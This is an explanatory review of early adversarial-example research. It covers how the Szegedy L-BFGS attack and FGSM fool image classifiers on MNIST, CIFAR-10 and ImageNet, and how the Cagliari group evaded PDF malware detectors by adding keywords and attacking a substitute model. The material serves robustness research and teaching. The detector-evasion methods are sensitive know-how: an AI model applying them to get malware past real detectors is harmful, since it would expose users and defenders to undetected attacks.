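# Adversarial examples against image classifiers: the early attacks on digits and objects, and why images were the easier setting

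## How image classifiers work and what counts as an adversarial image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the input's true class has not changed. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and the input is usually a picture. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in a set of MIT lecture notes called *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint to see. Researchers first reported this behaviour in deep neural networks in 2013. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, write that small perturbations still change the model's answer while leaving the picture looking the same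 to a person.

The attacker changes only the input to a trained model, leaving the model and its training data alone. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the two because a defence against one may not protect against the other.

An attacker can easily alter an image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can set the pixels directly. This assumption is much harder to justify for a malware detector, because its inputs are programs that must still work after the attacker edits them. So for all the early results, it is fair to ask whether images were simply the easy case.

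### Pictures as lists of numbers

A computer stores a grey picture as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour picture as three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually hold these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers tend to divide them by 255, so that in a grey picture 0 is black and 1 is white, and write them as a single list, x. A picture with n values is then a point in n-dimensional space, and changing the picture moves the point.

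Three collections of pictures appear in nearly all the early experiments. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, made by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 small colour photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They fall into ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all.

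ImageNet is far larger. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, known as AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical ImageNet classifier takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, thought MNIST and CIFAR-10 were too small and simple to test attacks or defences well, and preferred ImageNet. Because ImageNet is so large, though, most attack papers used only part of it.

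### From pixels to a label, and back again

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds some constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. At the end of the chain stands one score per class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as Z(x). A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

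F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The classifier's label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is the first class.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network's answer is, where θ stands for all the weights and constants and y for the true class. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is. Training lowers the loss by changing θ a little at a time, over many pictures.

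Mądry and colleagues explain in their lecture notes that an attacker uses the same loss function as in training, but keeps the model's parameters θ fixed and changes the image x to increase the loss.

To do that, the attacker has to know which way to push each pixel, which can be computed with backpropagation, the algorithm used in ordinary training. It starts at the loss and works backwards. For cross-entropy, the gradient at the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted for the true class. In the three-class example, with the first class correct, that gives −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so raising the first logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. From the gradient at a layer's output, the algorithm computes the gradients for that layer's weights and for its input, which is the output of the layer before. Training uses the weight gradients and needs the input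 gradients only to continue the calculation through earlier layers.

The input to the first layer is the picture, so applying the same rule once more gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker uses these rates, called the gradient with respect to the input, and discards the weight gradients. If a pixel's gradient is 3, brightening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03; if the gradient is −3, darkening it by 0.01 does the same. One forward pass and one backward pass produce all 784 numbers for a digit, or all 150,528 for a photograph. The estimate holds only for small changes because the network is not linear, and much of the difference between attacks is in how they handle this limit.

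### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture x′ and the original x, δ = x′ − x. Three measures of its size have become standard.

- **L0** is the number of pixels that differ at all. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values have changed.
- **L2** is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when a great many pixels each change slightly.
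- **L∞** is the largest change to any single value, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), with no limit on how many values change.

One way to alter an MNIST digit is to change each of its 784 pixels by 0.1, making dark pixels brighter and bright pixels darker. Another is to turn four black pixels white and leave the rest unchanged.

| Change to a 784-pixel digit | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 | 0.1 |
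| Four pixels go from 0 to 1 | 4 | √4 = 2 | 1 |

Measured by L0, the four white dots are a much smaller change than adding 0.1 to every value. Measured by L∞, they are ten times larger, and by L2 the two changes are similar in size. A claim that an attack needs only a "small" perturbation therefore means little without a named distance measure. L2 also depends on image size. A change of 0.1 to every value has an L2 length of 2.8 on an MNIST digit, about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 38.8 on an ImageNet input, though L∞ is 0.1 for all three. L2 figures from datasets with different image sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

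All of these distances are proxies for whether a person would see the same thing in both pictures. Without some limit, the attacker's task would be trivial. As *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) notes, an attacker could destroy whatever the picture showed and call the result a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human judgement perfectly, and use these three because earlier work did.

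### Two ways to state the attack

With a distance chosen, the attack becomes an optimisation problem, and researchers write it in two forms. One looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The other fixes a budget ε, the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and looks for the most damage within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

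Carlini and Wagner used the smallest-change form. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is based on the budget form, mostly with L∞, where ε is the most any pixel value may change.

Both require every value of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1. Otherwise a pixel could come out at 1.3, brighter than white, or −0.2, darker than black, and no such picture exists. The condition also limits which changes an attacker can make. Most of an MNIST picture is black background, and a pixel already at 0 can only get brighter, so an attacker who would gain by darkening it has to change other pixels instead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to enforce the limit, called clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it.

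The two forms are closely related. If you know the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel each picture, you can work out which pictures an attacker can defeat at any budget. Suppose these smallest changes have L∞ sizes of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.3 for five test pictures. The zero belongs to a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. (Papers differ on whether to count such pictures, and many leave them out.) An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can defeat the first three pictures, while one with a budget of 0.04 can defeat only the first two. A test at one budget gives the result for that budget alone. The budget form is often easier to work with, though, and it is enough for finding out whether a model holds up at a stated ε.

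In the budget form, an attacker can raise the loss without changing the label. In the three-class example, lowering the probability of the true class from 0.67 to 0.55 raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.60, but the classifier still picks the true class because it remains the most probable. The loss is convenient to maximize, but the attacker also has to check the resulting label.

Researchers usually can't solve either problem exactly for a large network, so attacks find good answers that aren't guaranteed to be the best. If the smallest change an attack finds is 0.05, an even smaller one may exist, and if an attack fails within a budget, a better attack may succeed. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack can establish an upper bound on a network's robustness, but a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

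### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Both formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one class, t, that the attacker picks. In the smallest-change form the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t, and in the budget form the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. Targeted attacks are harder. An attacker can turn them into an untargeted attack by running one for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original.

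How much the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters depends on the classes. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out. An untargeted attack that makes a classifier confuse the two counts as a success, but the error is much less serious than mistaking the dog for an airplane. Results for targeted attacks also depend on how the target is chosen, so Carlini and Wagner reported three figures for each attack: one for a wrong class chosen at random, one for the easiest and one for the hardest. With only two classes, as in a detector that sorts files into malware and harmless software, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

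Attacks are also divided by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights, and can use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or no access at all. Someone who receives all 1,000 probabilities for each picture learns much more than someone who receives only the top label, and someone who can't send in any pictures has to build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that papers use the same terms for different settings, so it helps to check what access a given black-box attacker has.

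Carlini and colleagues argue for using white-box attacks, even though they may look unrealistic because few companies publish the weights of a model they want to protect. Their argument rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but not necessarily the other way around.

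### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. For the five imaginary pictures, clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.04 and 40% at 0.1.

Reznik and colleagues give current figures for four ImageNet classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made against the model as it learns. They tested the classifiers on a random sample of 1,000 pictures with an L∞ budget of 4/255, so an attack could change each pixel value by at most four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The best classifier, Swin-L, had a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%. The weakest, ResNet-101, had a clean accuracy of 71.0% and a robust accuracy of 42.2%.

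Those robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. ResNet-101 had 46.5% accuracy against a single attack that takes 100 gradient steps. AutoAttack is stronger and brought accuracy more than four points lower, with the same model, images and perturbation budget.

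## The first attacks on digit and photograph classifiers

In 2013 two groups worked out how to use a classifier's gradient to make it misclassify an image. One group, mostly at the University of Cagliari in Italy, worked on computer security, where spammers and malware writers were already disguising their messages and files to get past filters. The other, mostly at Google and New York University, wanted to understand what deep neural networks learn. The two attacks are mathematically similar, but the groups tested them on very different classifiers.

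### Lowering a detector's score

The Cagliari attack grew out of malware detection. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov proposed in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov tried to evade their own detector, but their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a non-linear version. They attributed this to the non-linearity. Biggio and Roli thought the attack was too crude for a non-linear classifier, and that an attack that followed the gradient would do better.

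Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper from 2013 that went online four years later, tried this out, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Their classifiers sort samples into two classes, malicious and legitimate, by means of a single score, g(x). A score of zero or more means malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the lowest score within a budget, d_max:

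minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Biggio and colleagues push the score as low as the budget allows instead of stopping just below zero, where a defender could catch the sample by moving the threshold slightly.

Following the gradient downhill can go wrong. Training fixes the score only where there are training samples, and elsewhere it can take almost any value. The attack may wander into a flat region where the gradient is close to zero and the score is still positive, and stall there. To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues add a second term:

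minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples, xᵢ, that the attacker has collected. Each exponential equals 1 when x coincides with xᵢ and shrinks towards 0 as x moves away, at a rate set by h. Subtracting the sum therefore moves the altered sample towards regions where legitimate samples are common. The authors call this the mimicry term, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, the attacker only lowers the score.

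The algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the whole expression at the current sample and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the sample a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the sample is now further than d_max from the original, bring it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until the expression hardly falls any more.

### A 3 that passes for a 7

For the digits, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, treating the 3s as the malware. A linear SVM multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights so that the boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The score's gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every image.

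They measured the budget in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, and set it at 5,000 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. That is enough to turn about 20 black pixels white, or to change every one of the 784 pixels by about six levels. Each step used 10 grey levels, so the budget ran out after 500 steps.

Without the mimicry term, the SVM labelled the altered 3 a 7, although the picture looked only faintly like one. *AdversariaLib* (Corona, Biggio and Maiorca, 2016), which describes a software library that reruns the attack, says the altered 3s do not resemble a 7 at all. With the term weighted at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final picture looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. This picture may not be an adversarial example, since a person might no longer read it as a 3.

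This is slight evidence. The paper shows a single 3 attacked at two settings of λ, gives no success rate, and calls the experiment a toy example. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 account of the same work, explains that the Cagliari group chose digits because they are visual, which gives an attack on them a "semantic meaning". A reader can look at the altered picture and judge whether it is still a 3, which nobody can do with a list of numbers describing a file. Being easy to check by eye is only half of the claim that images were the easier setting. For a realistic test, the group went back to malware.

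### The PDF experiment

A PDF file consists of objects, and keywords indicate what each object does; /JavaScript, for example, marks code. The detector in this experiment counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file, with every count capped at 100. An attacker can easily add objects, because the format allows anyone to update a file by appending a new version, but removing an object may break the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the counts go up but never down, whereas an attacker can lighten or darken a pixel until it reaches white or black. The budget, d_max, was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add.

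They took 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and split them at random into training and test halves five times. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the budget rose from 0 to 50.

The linear SVM missed almost all of the malicious PDFs after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords to each. Because the SVM's gradient never changes, the best attack adds the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reaches the cap, and then moves on to the next. A non-linear SVM, which scores a file by its similarity to training examples, took somewhat more additions to evade.

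Neural networks resisted the plain attack much better because their score was almost flat around most malicious files. With no slope to follow, the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term (λ = 500) allowed the attack to lower the score, and evasion became much more common. A classifier can therefore look secure only because one particular attack gets stuck on it. Against linear SVMs, the same term made the attack less efficient because it drew the sample off the most direct path.

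Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the kind of classifier and the features but not the trained model. This attacker sends the detector 100 files, trains a substitute model on the labels it returns, and attacks the substitute. The attacker evaded detection only slightly less often than one with full knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018), a later survey of PDF attacks, reports that most of the classifiers failed after an attacker with limited knowledge added 30 to 40 keywords.

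The experiment altered only lists of counts. Biggio and colleagues thought it straightforward to turn the altered counts back into a file, but Maiorca and colleagues point out that the 2013 study never did so. Šrndić and Laskov produced working files the following year. The 2013 experiment shows that preventing an attacker from removing anything does not necessarily protect a detector, at least when the detector is linear. It does not show how much harder the attack becomes when the attacker has to produce a PDF that still opens and does harm.

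### The smallest change that fools a deep network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a different question. Most people assumed that a network which recognises a photograph will also recognise a copy with imperceptibly small changes, since such changes don't alter what the picture shows. To test the assumption, they looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network give the picture x a chosen wrong label, t:

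minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

This is a targeted attack in the smallest-change form. The condition on the label makes it hard to solve directly, because a label gives no gradient: it stays the same as the pixels change and then suddenly flips. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is now calculated as if t were the correct answer, so it falls as the network gives t a higher probability. The constant c sets the penalty for changing the picture. Suppose only three perturbations are available. The first has size 0 and leaves the loss at 5. The second has size 1 and lowers the loss to 0.5, which is enough to change the label to t. The third has size 3 and lowers the loss to 0.1.

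| c | Total, size 0 | Total, size 1 | Total, size 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10.5 | 30.1 | The picture stays as it was and the attack fails |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | The attack succeeds with the smaller change |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | The attack succeeds with a needlessly large change |

A good value of c only just lets the attack succeed, and it differs from picture to picture. So the attack needs one procedure to find the best perturbation for a given c and another to search for c.

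Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to find adversarial images. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also stores its recent steps and how the gradient changed along them. It uses this record to estimate the curvature and choose better directions and step lengths. The version they used keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) note that such an algorithm is practical here because it only has to optimise the pixels. There are 784 for a digit and 146,523 for the photographs they used, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of weights in the largest networks of the time.

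The search for c is a little confusing in the original. Szegedy and colleagues say that they look for the minimum c that works, but in their formula c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that works. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding whichever c gives the closest adversarial example. Tabacof and Valle put the constant on the loss instead, where the smallest working value is indeed the right one, and they spell out the search:

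1. Start with a very small weight on the loss.
2. Double the weight and run L-BFGS, and keep doing so until the network gives the altered picture the label t.
3. There is now a weight that works and one that fails, namely 0, for which the best perturbation is no change at all. Try the weight halfway between them.
4. If it works, save the perturbation and lower the upper end of the range to this weight. If it fails, raise the lower end.
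5. Repeat the last two steps until the range is negligibly small, and return the last perturbation that worked.

Each trial weight needs a complete run of L-BFGS, which could take up to 150 iterations in Tabacof and Valle's version. The result is still only approximate, because a neural network's loss is not convex (shaped like a single bowl). If it were, the penalty method would give the exact smallest change.

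The computation needed to find adversarial examples also limited their use in defence. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit network on a constantly refreshed mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples and brought its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with only weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The test used unaltered digits, so the result doesn't show that the network had become harder to attack. They got the gain only when they generated adversarial versions of each layer's outputs as well as of the pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) judged the method impractical at the time because every training step included one of these computationally heavy searches.

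### How far the pictures had to change

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six digit classifiers. Three were linear, with different amounts of weight decay. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last was a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. For each classifier, they reported the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training digits to 0%.

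| Classifier | Error on unaltered test digits | Average distortion | Same, as L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The distortion is the root mean square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), which measures the typical size of the change to a pixel. Multiplying it by √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel digit, gives the L2 distance. The last column shows this distance, which for a distortion of 0.058 is 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6. That is slightly less than the L2 distance from turning three black pixels white, but the attack spreads the change over far more of the picture.

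The classifier that needed the largest distortion was also the least accurate; it misclassified one in five test digits before any attack. The linear classifier with the least weight decay was about as easy to fool as the multi-layer networks, so depth can't be the whole cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* later attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of these models.

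The direction of a change to an image evidently matters far more than its size. Random noise about as large as the adversarial distortions did almost nothing. Even when Szegedy and colleagues made the digits hardly readable by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, accuracy was still 51%. It was 0% on the adversarial digits, which had distortions of about 0.06.

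Photographs needed even less distortion than digits. Against AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.006508, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the published figure "ostrich". The paper says the examples were picked strictly at random. It also reports that the attack found an adversarial example very close to the original for every picture tried, on every network, but it has no table of results for photographs like the one for digits.

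Per pixel value, the change to the photographs was about one-ninth of the smallest average change to the digits. The L2 distance was larger for the photographs because it grows with the number of values. It was roughly 2.5 if the formula covers all 150,528 values of an AlexNet input.

To examine how such a small change could lead to a different answer, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can stretch the difference between two inputs. The limits run from 2.75 to 11. Their product, an upper limit for the whole network leaving aside its normalisation steps, is about 790,000, though real pictures may never come near it. This limit is too high to rule out small adversarial perturbations, but it does not prove that they exist.

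"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit, even though nearly every picture has one close by. To test how fragile these pockets are, Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for digits and one for ImageNet photographs, then added random noise and checked the labels again. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to push the images out of the wrong class altogether. Adversarial images therefore fill sizeable regions rather than isolated points, though the regions around correctly classified originals were more stable.

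### Other networks and other training data

An adversarial example found by exploiting one network's exact weights might fool only that network. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues gave the digits altered for each of the six classifiers to the other five. Their results are easy to misread because some of the classifiers already made many mistakes on unaltered digits. This report therefore shows six of the results beside the error on the unaltered training digits and on digits with random noise.

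| Altered to fool (distortion) | Tested on | Error, altered | Error, unaltered | Error, noise 0.1 | Error, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.01 (0.1) | Linear, decay 0.0001 | 87.1% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, decay 1 (0.14) | Two layers of 100 | 48.1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Two layers of 200 (0.065) | Two layers of 100 | 20.3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Two layers of 100 (0.058) | Two layers of 200 | 6.6% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
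| Linear, decay 0.0001 (0.062) | Two layers of 100 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Two layers of 100 (0.058) | Linear, decay 1 | 21.1% | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% |

The first row shows strong transfer between two closely related models. In the second, digits altered to fool a linear classifier also fooled a multi-layer network almost half the time, while noise twice as large caused errors 5% of the time. In the last row, the attack had no visible effect. The classifier's error was about 21%, similar to that in the third row, but it made just as many mistakes on the unaltered digits.

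Between the two multi-layer networks, 6.6% of the altered digits transferred in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Noise of comparable size could not achieve these rates, but most of the digits still failed to transfer. The best transfer to the multi-layer networks came from the linear classifier that needed the largest distortion, so larger changes may explain some of its success.

A second experiment dealt with the training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. Test digits altered to fool a network from the first half caused 26.2% errors on the other network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% on the network trained on the other half, where noise of the same size caused 2.4%. They then enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1. The errors rose to 98% and 43%, against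 less than 3% for noise of that size. (The paper calls this an increase of 40%, though going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of two-thirds.)

Adversarial digits can fool networks trained on entirely different examples, but they rarely do when the change to the image is the smallest that fools the original network. An attacker targeting a hidden model would accept a larger change, as later attacks built on transfer did.

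### Who was first

Many accounts credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), for example, states that they were the first to show that a small, imperceptible perturbation can mislead a neural network. Biggio and Roli object to the broader claim that the study of attacks on machine learning began with Szegedy and colleagues' paper.

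Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could beat linear filters. The spammer misspells words that raise the message's spam score and adds words that lower it, starting with those that carry the most weight, so that a few edits are enough and the message stays readable. The linear attack on PDF keywords uses essentially the same method. Biggio and Roli say that two groups with different aims discovered the gradient attacks of 2013 in parallel.

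Biggio is arguing for his own work here, and one of his claims goes too far. *Wild Patterns* says that the Cagliari paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear classifiers. But that paper reports a linear SVM for the digits, as does *AdversariaLib*, and the paper's attacks on non-linear SVMs and neural networks all used PDF data. The longer history still has support from outsiders such as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), who also start in 2004 in *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*. They credit Szegedy and colleagues with the name "adversarial examples". They consider the work that followed new because it required the perturbation to be as small as possible.

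Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to stop at the first change that works, and will use whatever changes are available to get the most confident wrong answer. In their view, finding the smallest change that fools a model is a good way to measure its sensitivity but a poor way to measure its security.

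Biggio and Roli are right about the dates. Attacks on learned classifiers began with spam, and by 2013 the Cagliari group had a gradient attack on neural networks that could use a substitute model. But those networks had a single hidden layer and took keyword counts as input. Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, one of the best photograph classifiers of the time, with changes nobody could see. They also found that some adversarial digits fooled networks trained on other data, though the Cagliari group had already seen such transfer when samples made on its substitute model got past the real detector. The invisible changes were more surprising. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected to see significant changes to the objects or the background. A spam filter can miss a message because an opponent has added words to it, but a network that labels an apparently unchanged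 photograph an ostrich has failed at the task it seemed to have mastered.

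## The fast gradient sign method and its repeated form

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 was slow because it needed a complete optimisation run for every weight it tried, on every picture. A year later, Christian Szegedy and his Google colleagues Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens published an attack that needs only one gradient. It grew out of their argument, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

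### The worst change to a linear score

A linear classifier's score is the weighted sum of the pixels, wᵀx. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by at most ε. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

wᵀδ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The attacker can choose each term separately. If a pixel's weight is positive, the best change is +ε, and if it is negative, the best change is −ε. The worst perturbation within the budget is therefore

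δ = ε · sign(w)

where the sign is 1 for a positive weight, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. With n pixels and a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε·m·n.

For an MNIST digit, n = 784. If m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A shift of 9.8 is enough to move the classifier from 99.3% confidence in one class to 99.3% confidence in the other.

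Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because most of the terms cancel when the attacker adds or subtracts 0.25 at random. When all the weights have size 0.05, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35. The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 size, but the chosen one moves the score 28 times as far. The ratio is √n, so for a photograph of 150,528 values it would be about 388. This fits the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random noise did almost nothing, while tiny chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero.

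The shift is 9.8 before clipping. In an image with only black and white pixels, each pixel can change in only one direction. If the signs are evenly split, half the changes would take pixels outside the permitted range, and clipping would reduce the shift to about 4.9.

The Cagliari attack on PDF files also targeted a linear score, but its budget limited the total number of added keywords, so the best attack added the most favourable keyword first. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel without reducing how much the others can change. Images suit this kind of attack well because most pixel values in a photograph can be raised or lowered, and a faint change everywhere is hard to see.

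### From a linear score to a network

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers often make them behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. A common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of the picture, with the gradient in place of the weights:

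x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and wrote η for the perturbation and J for the loss. If three pixels have gradients of 3, −0.02 and 0 and the budget is 0.1 per pixel, the first gets brighter by 0.1, the second gets darker by 0.1 and the third stays the same. The attack ignores the size of each gradient because the budget applies to each pixel separately.

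For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the target t, so the sign in front of ε is negative:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Neither formula guarantees that the label changes.

### Digits, small photographs and a panda

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the untargeted attack on four classifiers. Two were linear: a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s, and a softmax classifier for all ten digits. The other two were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

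| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error on altered pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression had misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. For this classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. For the maxout networks it only approximates that perturbation, but it still made them misclassify almost 90% of the images, with very high confidence.

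The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. The ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's number format is the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below the precision of its input.

The maximum change to each pixel was about 35 times larger for the digits than for the panda, and people could still read the digits easily. An MNIST pixel mostly records whether there is ink at that point, so when a black pixel is raised from 0 to 0.25, it turns dark grey and the reader still sees no ink. A photograph uses intermediate shades to show texture and form, so a change of 0.25, or 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, would be plainly visible.

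*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a program rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can flip the rounded value of at most that 6%, or about 47 pixels. Rounding alone kept an ordinary network's error to at most 11.4% against a repeated version of FGSM.

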